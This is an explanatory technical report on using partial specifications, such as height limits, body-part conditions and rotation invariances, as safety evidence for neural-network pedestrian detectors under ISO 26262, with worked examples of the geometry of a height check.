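# Checking necessary conditions and invariants as safety evidence for neural network perception

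## Why a pedestrian classifier cannot be fully specified, and what can be stated instead

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image, stored as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel, and returns a label from a fixed list. In the simplest case, the list has two labels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) writes the pedestrian classifier as a function, *Pedestrian*: PixelArray → {yes, no}, whose output depends on whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. An object detector returns a rectangular box around each object it detects and a class for each box. For one street scene, it may return boxes for two pedestrians, a cyclist and a van.

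Both kinds of program are now usually neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers collect images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs mostly agree with the labels. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses to recognise a person.

The network will still make mistakes, and a false negative, where it misses a pedestrian, can be fatal. In March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's automated driving group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported that the radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing her class between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and according to the official findings quoted by Streetsblog California (2019), it never classified her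 as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also treated objects of unknown class as stationary, so its classification errors led to wrong predictions of where she was going.

A false positive occurs when the classifier reports a pedestrian where there is none. If the car brakes hard in response, it may cause a collision with the traffic behind it. In 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of about 295,000 Honda vehicles after reports that their automatic emergency braking had activated without apparent cause. The agency listed 475 incidents, three crashes and eight injuries. These figures cover unwanted braking in general and do not show how often a false pedestrian detection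 caused it.

A detector normally gives each bounding box a score and reports only the boxes that score above a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold so that the detector misses fewer pedestrians, but it will then raise more false alarms.

### What ISO 26262 expects of software

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning safety from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following the standard first analyze the hazards. For each hazardous event, they state a safety goal, for example that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally, and assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level determines which forms of testing, review and documentation the standard recommends, and how strongly. Salay and Czarnecki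 count 83 such methods in Part 6, which covers software.

The standard relies on the principle that sufficient rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level, rather than on measuring the software's error rate and keeping it under a limit.

The development process follows the V model. On the left arm of the V, engineers refine the safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, an architecture and finally units of code, and they verify each refinement against the level above it. On the right arm, they test the units, then the integrated software, then the whole system, each against the specification at the same level on the left. The results go into a safety case, which should let an assessor trace any piece of the implementation back to the hazard it helps to control.

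Testing requires a complete specification, because a tester who does not know the right output for an input cannot say whether the software passed. This is a reasonable requirement for much conventional software. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of detecting any obstacle within 10 metres, which engineers could specify precisely and program using sensors and signal processing. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres, however, cannot be fully specified.

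### Where the specification breaks down

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), of the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, described the difficulty soon after the standard appeared, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. They start from the point that an engineer needs a model of the world to turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. For an airbag, the model equates an accident with a certain acceleration. This is too simple, and they cite a German court case in which a pothole produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag. But the airbag model at least exists before design work starts, so engineers can analyse it and estimate where it will fail.

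Object recognition has no such model at the outset. Developers cannot describe all existing objects and their classes, so they have only samples. A learning procedure generalises from these samples after the developers have made the main design decisions. Spanfelner and colleagues call models of this kind underspecified. This leaves a gap in the left arm of the V, because nobody can refine the safety goal into software requirements whose correct implementation would guarantee it. Module tests can still show that the learning algorithm and the network's code work as designed, but Spanfelner and colleagues consider classic verification "largely ineffective" with respect to the safety goals.

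Their paper deals with objects and driving situations in general. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) introduced the pedestrian example in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, where they asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They reasoned that a vehicle operating in a human world has to perceive human categories, and that rules capture such categories only partly.

Philosophy and psychology give this some support. On the classical theory, a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as "unmarried" and "man" are supposed to be for "bachelor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to find such definitions have had few successes, none of them beyond dispute. Experiments also show that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others, such as apples over plums among fruit, and recognise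 the typical ones faster, which a definition alone does not explain. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (Rouder and Ratcliff, 2006), which Salay and his co-authors rely on, found that people rely on rules when the things to be sorted are easily confused and on remembered examples when they are distinct. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field has largely accepted that concepts involve a mixture of typical features, stored examples and background theories.

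This evidence concerns how people sort things. It does not prove that "pedestrian" has no definition, and a traffic code can supply one. But that definition would use words such as "person" and "on foot", whereas the classifier receives pixels. No one can state a rule that selects, from all possible pixel arrays, exactly those that show a person on foot. The argument of Spanfelner and colleagues depends only on the lack of such a rule, so it would stand even if psychologists returned to the classical theory.

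Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first check whether they can avoid the pedestrian category by substituting a stronger requirement that they can specify, such as avoiding every obstacle, and, if so, program that requirement conventionally. Often this will not be enough. Classifying an object as a pedestrian lets the planner allow for sudden changes of direction, and if a collision with one of two obstacles is unavoidable, it matters greatly which one is a person.

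### Why a training set is no substitute

A set of labelled images specifies the right output only for the images it contains. Spanfelner and colleagues accept sample data as a partial specification in this limited sense. However, even thousands of hours of recorded driving cover a very small portion of all possible situations. A proper specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs with a single statement.

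Training does not count as verification either. It fits the network to the examples, so the network's agreement with them is expected and is not independent evidence. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to a few points from a sine curve. The line passes close to each of those points but is wrong almost everywhere else.

Salay and Czarnecki add that a network may learn incidental details of the training images. They also note that dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative dataset contains few of them, and that road conditions change after the data is collected. Testing on new images helps estimate how often the network errs under similar conditions, and Spanfelner and colleagues themselves recommend such statistical validation, with an accepted residual risk. However, this testing does not restore the chain of requirements that ISO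 26262 relies on.

To measure what is lost, Salay and Czarnecki went through the methods that the standard recommends for verification and for testing and judged which of them remain usable when no specification is available. For each integrity level *a* they computed a score:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not, and R(m, a) is the weight of the recommendation, 1 for "recommended" and 2 for "highly recommended". If a level had one highly recommended method and two recommended ones, losing the highly recommended one would leave a score of 2/4, or 0.5. Averaged over the four levels, the score without a specification was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, so about half of the recommended methods, by weight, become unusable.

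These figures assume that people can understand the implementation. For a component that has a specification but whose inner workings nobody can interpret, the scores were 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A trained network typically lacks a specification and is also uninterpretable. A method that fails under either condition is of no use for such a network, so the network's scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

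The scores are rough because they rest on the authors' judgement of each method and count recommendations rather than the faults a method would find. They may also make the situation look better than it is, since some of the remaining methods, such as tests of interfaces or resource use, treat the network as a piece of software and do not show whether it recognises people. In 2017 Salay and colleagues had asked more broadly which techniques for individual software units apply to machine learning at all, and estimated that about 40% do not. Many of these are rules for program code, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

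### Partial specifications

The 2017 paper recommended that, for functions such as pedestrian recognition, the standard stop demanding a complete specification and require partial ones where possible. The 2018 report supplied the definitions, and Salay and Czarnecki devoted a 2019 conference paper to the idea.

A partial specification is a constraint, in a formal language, that every input and output of a component must satisfy. Let F be the function that the component should compute, and I any input. The general form is a pair of conditions:

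for all I: if I satisfies *pre*, then the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

The precondition *pre* selects the inputs to which the statement applies, and the postcondition *post* restricts the output. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification must permit at least one and may permit several.

For a classifier with the outputs yes and no, two kinds of constraint are particularly useful. A **necessary condition** C holds for every member of the class:

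F(I) = yes ⇒ I satisfies C

In the pedestrian example, the condition is a height limit, and anything taller is not a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues set the limit at 9 feet (2.7 metres) in 2017 and suggested using it to filter out false positives. The 2018 report uses 8 feet (2.4 metres). Neither text derives its figure, and both figures are best read as illustrations. The lower limit catches more false detections but is more likely to reject a real person, such as someone with a child on their shoulders.

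A **sufficient condition** works in the other direction, since only members of the class satisfy it:

I satisfies C ⇒ F(I) = yes

The example here is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. This condition is not necessary, because many pedestrians do not meet it, such as a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden behind another object. It may not be strictly sufficient either, because a shop-window mannequin meets it. Salay and Czarnecki therefore attach the words "with high likelihood" to both conditions. Checking the description on an image is even harder, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian" is. They call this the grounding problem.

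Whether a condition is necessary or sufficient determines which error a check can find. The output is a false positive if the network outputs yes for an object that breaks a true necessary condition, and a false negative if it outputs no for an object that meets a true sufficient condition. A height limit used as a necessary condition cannot uncover a missed pedestrian, and it would not have flagged the failure in Tempe.

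The other main kind of constraint compares outputs on related inputs. Let g be a change of the input, such as shifting or rotating the image, and g′ a change of the output. The function F has the property of **equivariance** with respect to this pair if

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)) for all I

**Invariance** is the special case in which g′ changes nothing:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for all I

In Salay and Czarnecki's example of an invariant, a classifier that outputs yes for an image should still output yes after the image's content moves one pixel to the right. They also mention non-geometric invariants involving snow, lighting, season and clutter. Their example of equivariance is a program that lowers the resolution of images, where rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle. A pedestrian detector should also be equivariant. If the image shifts ten pixels to the right, the box around the pedestrian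 should shift with it and keep the same size and class.

Requiring that a one-pixel shift never change the right answer, for all images I, is too strong. It would imply that a thousand such shifts in succession never change the answer either, yet by then the pedestrian may have left the picture. The statement therefore needs a precondition, such as that the person stays wholly within the frame.

If the specification were complete, every invariance would follow from the postcondition and would not need to be listed separately. In a partial specification, invariances add information because they relate the outputs for two images without fixing the correct output for either, so nobody has to label the altered image to check them. However, a classifier that answered "no" for every image would satisfy every invariance and every necessary condition while missing every pedestrian. Only a sufficient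 condition or a labelled example would reveal this failure.

Salay and Czarnecki mention several looser forms of prior knowledge. The heights of pedestrians may follow a known statistical distribution, which can show that a whole data set is unusual but not that a single output is wrong. Context can also supply constraints, such as that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. The Tempe crash is a warning that such constraints have to be true. The Uber software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the official findings noted that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

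The paper identifies uses for partial specifications at five stages: assembling and checking the data, choosing the type of model, training it, verifying the trained network, and monitoring its outputs in operation. It also proposes amending the standard to require developers to state the strongest partial specification they can find, meaning the one that leaves the least to machine learning, and to set separate requirements for the data that must cover the rest.

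## Choosing properties and stating them so they can be checked

Engineers looking for a strong partial specification should start from the accident it has to prevent. If they start from whatever is easiest to write down, they may end up with only a height limit, which does not check for missed pedestrians, usually the worse hazard.

### From a hazard to a property

The engineer first names the hazard and traces it to an error in the perception component. For example, a false negative can cause a failure to brake, and a false positive can cause unwanted braking.

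Restating a safety goal so that it can be checked brings in assumptions. Spanfelner and colleagues take the goal that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally and refine it into a requirement that the brake must not activate unless the system has detected an obstacle. The requirement is easier to check, but it does not mean the same thing as the goal. If the detector reports an obstacle that does not exist, the brake may activate without violating the requirement. The detector therefore needs its own requirement.

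Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out in 2018 that engineers can specify the whole system precisely even when they cannot specify its perception task. Their example is an automatic emergency brake:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times". While the automated vehicle (AV) is moving, it must stay more than a distance Δ from the objects around it. The formula contains no terms for images or boxes, but it helps to sort the network's errors. A later lecture, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021), showed two misclassifications from a simulated emergency brake, one of no concern and the other a hazard. Salay and Czarnecki make a similar distinction among outputs. If only the position of a box matters for safety, the class label does not need the same rigour.

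Practitioners find it hard to break requirements down in this way. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and 90% of them discussed the subject. One thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour by refining requirements down the V model. Another asked what it means to cover "pedestrian children" in a dataset, and whether to count by box size, surroundings or the variety of children. The interviewees often worked from driving scenarios and from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system should work.

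After choosing which error to address, the engineer collects domain knowledge relevant to it. For a false negative, this means facts of the form "whatever looks like this is a pedestrian", and for a false positive, facts of the form "no pedestrian is like this". Possible sources include anatomy, traffic law, accident reports and the camera's data sheet.

A property should contain only quantities a tester can measure. "The detector recognises people who are clearly visible" is too vague. A better version is "For every daytime image in which a person stands 5 to 40 metres away, wholly inside the frame and with head, torso and both legs visible, the detector returns a pedestrian box that matches the person's true box." A laser scanner can supply the distance, and human annotators can record which body parts are visible.

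"Matches" needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common threshold such as 0.5 may be too loose. Suppose a person's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the image turns by 10 degrees around the box's centre. The upright rectangle that encloses the turned box is 40·cos 10° + 100·sin 10° ≈ 57 pixels wide and 100·cos 10° + 40·sin 10° ≈ 105 pixels high. A detector that returned the old box would still reach an IoU of about 0.67 and pass. With a very strict threshold, a correct detection could fail, because people do not fill the corners of their boxes and the calculated rectangle is therefore larger than the correct box.

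Before running the check, the engineer should look for real-world counterexamples. Performers on stilts can exceed a height limit. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus has a head, torso and legs, so it violates the condition that these parts are sufficient to identify a person. For each counterexample, the engineer can narrow the precondition, change the limit, or keep the property and list the exception. Narrowing the precondition may leave some people unchecked. For example, a property restricted to people with two visible legs may be true, but it excludes many wheelchair users. The record should name the people or situations left out so that other tests can cover them.

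### Which error each property can expose

| Property | Example | What a violation means, if the property is true | What the check cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Every reported pedestrian is under 2.4 metres tall | False positive | Any missed pedestrian |
| Sufficient condition | The detector reports every figure with a connected head, torso, arms and legs | False negative | False alarms, and misses of people who do not fit the description |
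| Invariance | The answer stays the same when the image turns by 5 degrees | One of the two answers is wrong | Errors that occur on both images |
| Equivariance | The box moves ten pixels when the image does | At least one of the two boxes is wrong | Boxes that are wrong in the same way on both images |

Suppose a classifier outputs "pedestrian" for an upright image and "no pedestrian" for a rotated copy. Either the first output is a false positive or the second is a false negative, and comparing them doesn't show which. If the tester knows that the upright image contains a pedestrian, the second output is the false negative. So although an invariance check needs no labels, a team worried about missed pedestrians should run it on images known to contain them.

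Seshia and colleagues describe a wider range of properties for neural networks. Robustness properties require that small changes to the pixels change the output little or not at all. Monotonicity properties require the output to follow an ordering of the inputs. For example, a higher income should never hurt a loan application. Some fairness properties compare how often an outcome occurs in different groups. For pedestrian detection, such a property might compare miss rates for adults and children, and no single image could violate it. Other properties concern the distribution of the inputs, the coverage of a test suite, or the learning algorithm itself.

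Temporal properties apply to behaviour over a sequence of inputs. For example, a tracked object should not keep changing class. The software in the Tempe crash would have violated this property.

The taxonomy also separates trace properties, which a single run of the network can violate, from hyperproperties, which require a comparison of several runs. Necessary and sufficient conditions are trace properties, while invariances are hyperproperties over pairs of runs. Seshia and colleagues note that in theory invariances are not much harder to verify or test. In a moving car, however, a monitor can check the height of a reported pedestrian from a single output but has to run the network a second time to check an invariance.

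### The grounding problem

A sufficient condition is the most direct way to look for missed pedestrians, and it is also the hardest to check. Salay and Czarnecki write theirs in first-order logic:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The formula slightly loosens their description of a body with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, because it omits the standing posture and does not connect the head to anything. The larger difficulty is the grounding problem. A program cannot evaluate Leg(l) because nobody can define a leg in pixels either.

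Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language closer to the image. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, which represents a body as a flexible arrangement of parts that software can match against pixels. Although developers train the model partly from examples, Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because people can inspect it and understand what it covers. Using the model makes the condition checkable, but the condition's correctness then depends on how well the model has learned the parts.

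Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, looked for body parts in the intermediate layers of the detector under test. Each of these layers produces a grid of numbers. For each body part, they attached a small model to one layer. At each position in the grid, the model computes a weighted sum of the layer's values and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the position shows, for example, an arm. They trained these models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, and left the detector unchanged.

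They then checked the rule that body parts belong to a person:

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p), for each pixel p

A visible body part is a sufficient condition for a person being present, so if a model finds a body part and the detector finds no person, the detector has probably missed one. The models output confidences rather than true or false, so the monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, a rule "if *a* then *b*" has the truth value 1 − *a* + *a·b*. If the arm model gives 0.9 and the detector's confidence in a person is 0.1, the rule's truth value is 0.19. The monitor outputs one minus this value, 0.81, and raises an alarm if that exceeds a threshold.

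Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They measured how well the monitor separated errors from correct output on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.83 and 0.85 for single pixels, but only 0.63 and 0.70 on the more practical question of whether an image contained a substantial miss. The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor's best F1 score on Mask R-CNN was 0.47, while an alarm on every image would score 0.43 because they classed 27.7% of the test images as faulty.

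They also tested the converse, that a person should have a body part. This is a necessary condition, and violations of it expose false positives. On Mask R-CNN the separation was much better, at about 0.93. But only 1.6% of the boxes were false positives by their definition, and the best F1 score was 0.25, so either the monitor found at most a quarter of the false boxes or at most a quarter of its alarms were correct.

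The part models were inaccurate. On Mask R-CNN, their overlap with the true regions ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes. They also depend on the detector's intermediate values, so if those contain no information about a person, the rule cannot reveal the miss. The method was more useful for finding patterns of failure. The researchers inspected the lowest-scoring images and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. They also warn that rules about anatomy can carry human bias and lead to unfair safety guarantees.

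Another approach is to mine descriptions of pedestrians from text. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, collected words that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" in Google's book collection and filtered them by similarity of meaning. The 135 remaining terms yielded 57 simple relations, including "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and the less useful "pedestrian has-a motorist". They added more relations, such as carrying an umbrella or riding a horse, from five image datasets.

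These relations are true of only some pedestrians, so they are neither necessary nor sufficient conditions, and no single output can violate them. Barzamini and colleagues used them to find gaps in a training set, then added 2,797 images with the missing attributes. One detector's mean average precision on test images, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.27. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 0.25, so most of the gain came from more data. For property checks, the list is probably more useful as a source of counterexamples. For example, a person in a wheelchair or on a horse can break a rule that pedestrians have two visible legs.

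Simulators avoid the problem in another way. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, propose using them to build formal specifications for perception. In a simulator, a pedestrian is an entry in the description of the scene, so nobody has to define one in pixels. Seshia and colleagues state a robustness property on this basis. If R(s) is the image rendered from scene s, then

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

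so similar scenes must lead to similar outputs. The property covers rendered images, and the team needs separate evidence that it carries over to the camera.

A team could also have another trained model judge whether an image shows a leg or a pedestrian. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, make this easy to set up because the question can be in plain English. But the judge needs testing too. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) used an automatic detector to check whether altered images still showed the original object, and compared its decisions with those of seven people. The detector and the people agreed on 521 of 699 images, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 images in which people still recognised the object and passed 79 in which they did not. An invariance test that relied on such a judge would discard some valid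 images and report some violations on images whose correct answer had changed.

The judge may also share the weakness under test. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that most of the vision-language models they tried were clearly less accurate on objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, with 97.7% accuracy. A team testing rotation should therefore first check its judge on rotated images.

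### Setting a range for rotation

Invariances largely avoid the grounding problem because checking them means comparing two outputs, which doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. But the engineer does have to specify a range. For example, to check that a network still detects a pedestrian when the picture is slightly rotated, "slightly" has to be replaced with a number of degrees.

The range of rotations must not include angles at which the correct label changes. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn and is ambiguous at some angles in between. A "straight ahead" arrow sign becomes "turn right" after a quarter turn. A digit or sign classifier therefore needs a limit well below these angles. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian at any angle, so the limit for pedestrians has to come from the ODD, in particular from how far the camera can roll relative to a person standing upright.

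An engineer can estimate the range of camera tilt by adding its separate causes. Suppose the camera's mounting is accurate to 1 degree, the car body leans up to 4 degrees in bends, and the steepest banked road in the ODD slopes by 5 degrees. In the worst case these add up to 10 degrees, so the range is −10 to +10 degrees. These figures are invented, and a real project would take them from the vehicle and the road network. The engineer can then search for counterexamples to the range. For example, if the car may park with two wheels on a 15-centimetre kerb, and its wheels are 1.6 metres apart, it tilts by roughly another 5 degrees. The engineer then has to widen the range or exclude this case from the ODD.

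The engineer must also decide where to measure the angle from. Some test images from real cameras already have a roll of several degrees. If an image starts at 6 degrees and the tester turns it another 10 in the same direction, the result lies outside the intended range. Measuring from the true vertical avoids this, provided the vehicle recorded its roll with each image.

People who lean or lie down need a separate property. Camera roll rotates the whole scene, but when someone leans or falls, only that person rotates, by up to 90 degrees. A network might pass every test with rotated images and still miss someone lying on the road, so extending the range of camera roll to 90 degrees would not be enough. The team needs images of people lying down, or simulated scenes in which only the person rotates.

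### Limits based on human performance

No simple calculation gives a limit for frost, blur or poor contrast. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the limit on human decisions instead. They argue that if a change in an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

They started from a published checklist of computer vision hazards and selected eight image changes, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They measured each change by its visible effect rather than by the software's settings, because brightening helps in a dark image and harms in a bright one. Their measure is

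Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

where VIF, visual information fidelity, is an established measure of image quality that equals 1 for an unharmed image.

About 2,000 online participants then viewed original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Each type of change had 1,000 pairs of images, and five people judged each image. The limit is the value of Δv where human accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost this was 0.84, so people stayed accurate even in severe frost. A second limit, 0.91 for frost, is the value where people's answers stopped being consistent with their answers on the original images.

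The two limits lead to two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the first limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the network to keep its answer on images altered up to the second limit at least as often as it does under barely visible changes. This second requirement can be checked without labels. Both requirements concern rates, so one changed answer does not violate them. They are weaker than an invariance that must hold for every image, and more realistic for a trained network.

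None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some of the shortfalls were tiny. Under added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell by an estimated 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero, and here the sum is about 0.015. With the same uncertainty, a network with no measured drop would also have failed. The tests therefore did not establish that the networks were reliable to this standard, but in cases like this one they also did not show that the networks were worse on altered images.

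The limits apply only to the task and the kind of images used in the experiment. On a second dataset with much smaller images, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A pedestrian detector would need its own experiment with street scenes. Rotation was not among the eight changes. VIF is not suited to rotation because VIF models a change as weakening the image or adding noise locally, whereas rotation moves the content. The rotation angle would serve as the measure instead.

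Research on how people perceive rotation gives only rough guidance. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that people notice the rotation of a natural image at about 3.6 degrees, give or take 1.5. A network's answer should certainly not change under a rotation too small for people to notice, so this figure is a sensible minimum for the range. It is little help in setting the maximum, because noticing a rotation is very different from failing to recognise what the image shows.

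A human limit also depends on how long people can look at the image. In the study by Ollikka and colleagues, people identified 98.9% of objects in unusual poses when they could look as long as they liked, and clearly fewer when the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. The objects were turned in three dimensions, so the figures do not transfer directly to camera roll. The engineer should still choose a viewing time and justify it, for example from how quickly a driver would have to react.

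A requirement based on human limits also does not guarantee safety. If glare in the ODD is so strong that people cannot recognise a pedestrian, the requirement no longer applies even though the pedestrian is still there. The designers then need another sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD.

### Networks with no pedestrian output

Some driving systems have no separate pedestrian detector. In end-to-end control, a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands such as a steering angle. Seshia and colleagues cite an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia as an example. A limit on pedestrian height cannot apply to such a network because its output includes no pedestrian detections to check.

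One can still state properties of the commands. In the 2021 lecture, Seshia gives an end-to-end controller as an example of a component with its own robustness property, which is that inputs close to a given input should lead to similar outputs. Another possible property is equivariance. For example, one might expect mirroring the image to reverse the sign of the steering angle. This fails on ordinary roads, where traffic keeps to one side, so the property needs a precondition such as an empty track without lane markings.

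Engineers can also turn a sufficient condition for braking into a requirement. For example, if a person is standing in the car's lane 20 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the network must command strong braking. Engineers can set up this situation in a simulator or on a test track. A violation reveals dangerous behaviour, but it does not show whether the network failed to recognise the person or recognised them and output the wrong command.

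Part models like those of Schwalbe and colleagues might help tell these cases apart, because they use a network's intermediate values and do not need a pedestrian output. Schwalbe and colleagues tested theirs only on object detectors. Even if such a model found a clear signal for "person" inside a driving network, the braking command might not depend on that signal, so the team would still have to test the braking itself.

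## Checking a height limit on detected pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki propose a height limit of 8 feet (2.44 metres). Checking it requires the detected object's actual height, which neither the image nor the detector's box contains. The limit therefore may not be the easiest of these properties to check, even though it doesn't require defining a leg or a torso.

### From pixels to metres

A 1.8-metre person standing 20 metres from a camera appears as tall in the image as a 3.6-metre statue at 40 metres or an 18-centimetre doll at 2 metres. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* that a single image has no metric scale. Many classifiers also receive only the part of the image inside the detection box, resized to a standard size, which removes the box's original size and position. The height check therefore needs the box's coordinates,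 the camera's calibration and some information about distance.

The calculation uses the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a single point through which light travels in straight lines. For an upright object of height H at distance Z, similar triangles give an image height h (in pixels) of f·H/Z, where f is the focal length, also in pixels. Solving for H gives

H = Z · h / f

A lidar (laser scanner), a radar or a pair of stereo cameras can supply the distance Z, which must not depend on an assumed height. Zhang and colleagues point out that many detectors that estimate 3D positions from one camera use the same formula in reverse and calculate Z from an estimate of the height H. If a team uses such a distance in the check, the result is that same estimate of H. For example, if the detector assumes people are 1.77 metres tall, the check would give a height of 1.77 metres for a five-metre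 figure on a billboard.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the height of the box corresponds to the distance to the object's nearest surface, not its centre. The difference matters a great deal for large vehicles. For a person about 0.7 metres deep, using the distance to the centre adds about 3 centimetres to the calculated height at 20 metres and 13 centimetres at 5 metres. A lidar measures the distance to the front surface, which is the distance the formula needs.

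Without a distance sensor, the program can assume that the road is flat. Let c be the camera's height above the road. The feet of a person at distance Z then appear d = f·c/Z pixels below the horizon, and combining the two formulas gives

H = c · h / d

The focal length and the distance cancel out, so the program needs only the camera's height, the height of the box and the number of pixels from the horizon to the feet.

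For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted 1.5 metres above the road, and a 1.8-metre person stands 20 metres away. The person's box is 1,000 × 1.8 / 20 = 90 pixels high, and their feet are 1,000 × 1.5 / 20 = 75 pixels below the horizon. The distance formula (20 × 90 / 1,000) and the ground-plane formula (1.5 × 90 / 75) both give a height of 1.8 metres, so the person passes the check with either formula.

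### When the horizon or the distance is wrong

The horizon moves in the image whenever the camera pitches up or down. With this camera, a pitch of 1° moves it by about 17.5 pixels. Suppose the car's nose dips by 1° and the software keeps using the old horizon. The feet now appear only 57.5 pixels below it, and the calculated height is 1.5 × 90 / 57.5 ≈ 2.35 metres, which is still 9 centimetres under the limit.

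At 40 metres the same person's box is 45 pixels high, and the feet lie 37.5 pixels below the true horizon. The same error reduces that distance to 20 pixels, so the calculated height is 1.5 × 45 / 20 ≈ 3.4 metres and the check rejects a real pedestrian.

For a small pitch error δ, in radians, the calculated height is

H / (1 − Z·δ/c)

The formula does not include focal length, so a sharper camera does not help, but mounting the camera higher does. With an error of 1°, a 1.8-metre person fails the check beyond about 22.5 metres and a 2-metre person beyond about 15.5 metres. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so the error is likely to occur when the car is responding to a hazard. If the nose rises, the estimated heights are too small. Real people then pass, but so does a 3-metre-tall false detection at 40 metres, because its estimated height is about 2 metres.

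Slopes have the same effect. If the road ahead rises by 2%, a person 40 metres away stands 0.8 metres higher than the flat-road formula assumes, and the formula estimates a height of 3.9 metres for someone who is 1.8 metres tall. Even standing on a 15-centimetre kerb raises that person's estimated height to 2.0 metres, at any distance.

A lidar distance avoids these errors, but the program has to pick the laser points that belong to the person. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that the outline of a distant object also contains points from things in front of it and, near its edge, from the background. If the program uses the distance of a wall at 30 metres for a person at 20, it calculates a height of 2.7 metres and rejects the person. The paper's method drops points whose depth does not fit the object, with a tolerance of 1.5 metres for pedestrians,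 and reports a detection only if at least three points remain. This requirement also removes real pedestrians who have fewer than three usable laser points.

### Setting a tolerance

To protect real pedestrians, the check should reject a box only if the smallest height consistent with the measurement errors is above the limit. Let e be the largest error, in pixels, that the team expects in the position of the horizon. The program then rejects a box only if

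c · h / (d + e) > 2.44 metres

where d is the distance in pixels from the estimated horizon to the feet. For the person at 40 metres and an allowance of 1°, this gives 1.5 × 45 / (20 + 17.5) = 1.8 metres, so the person passes.

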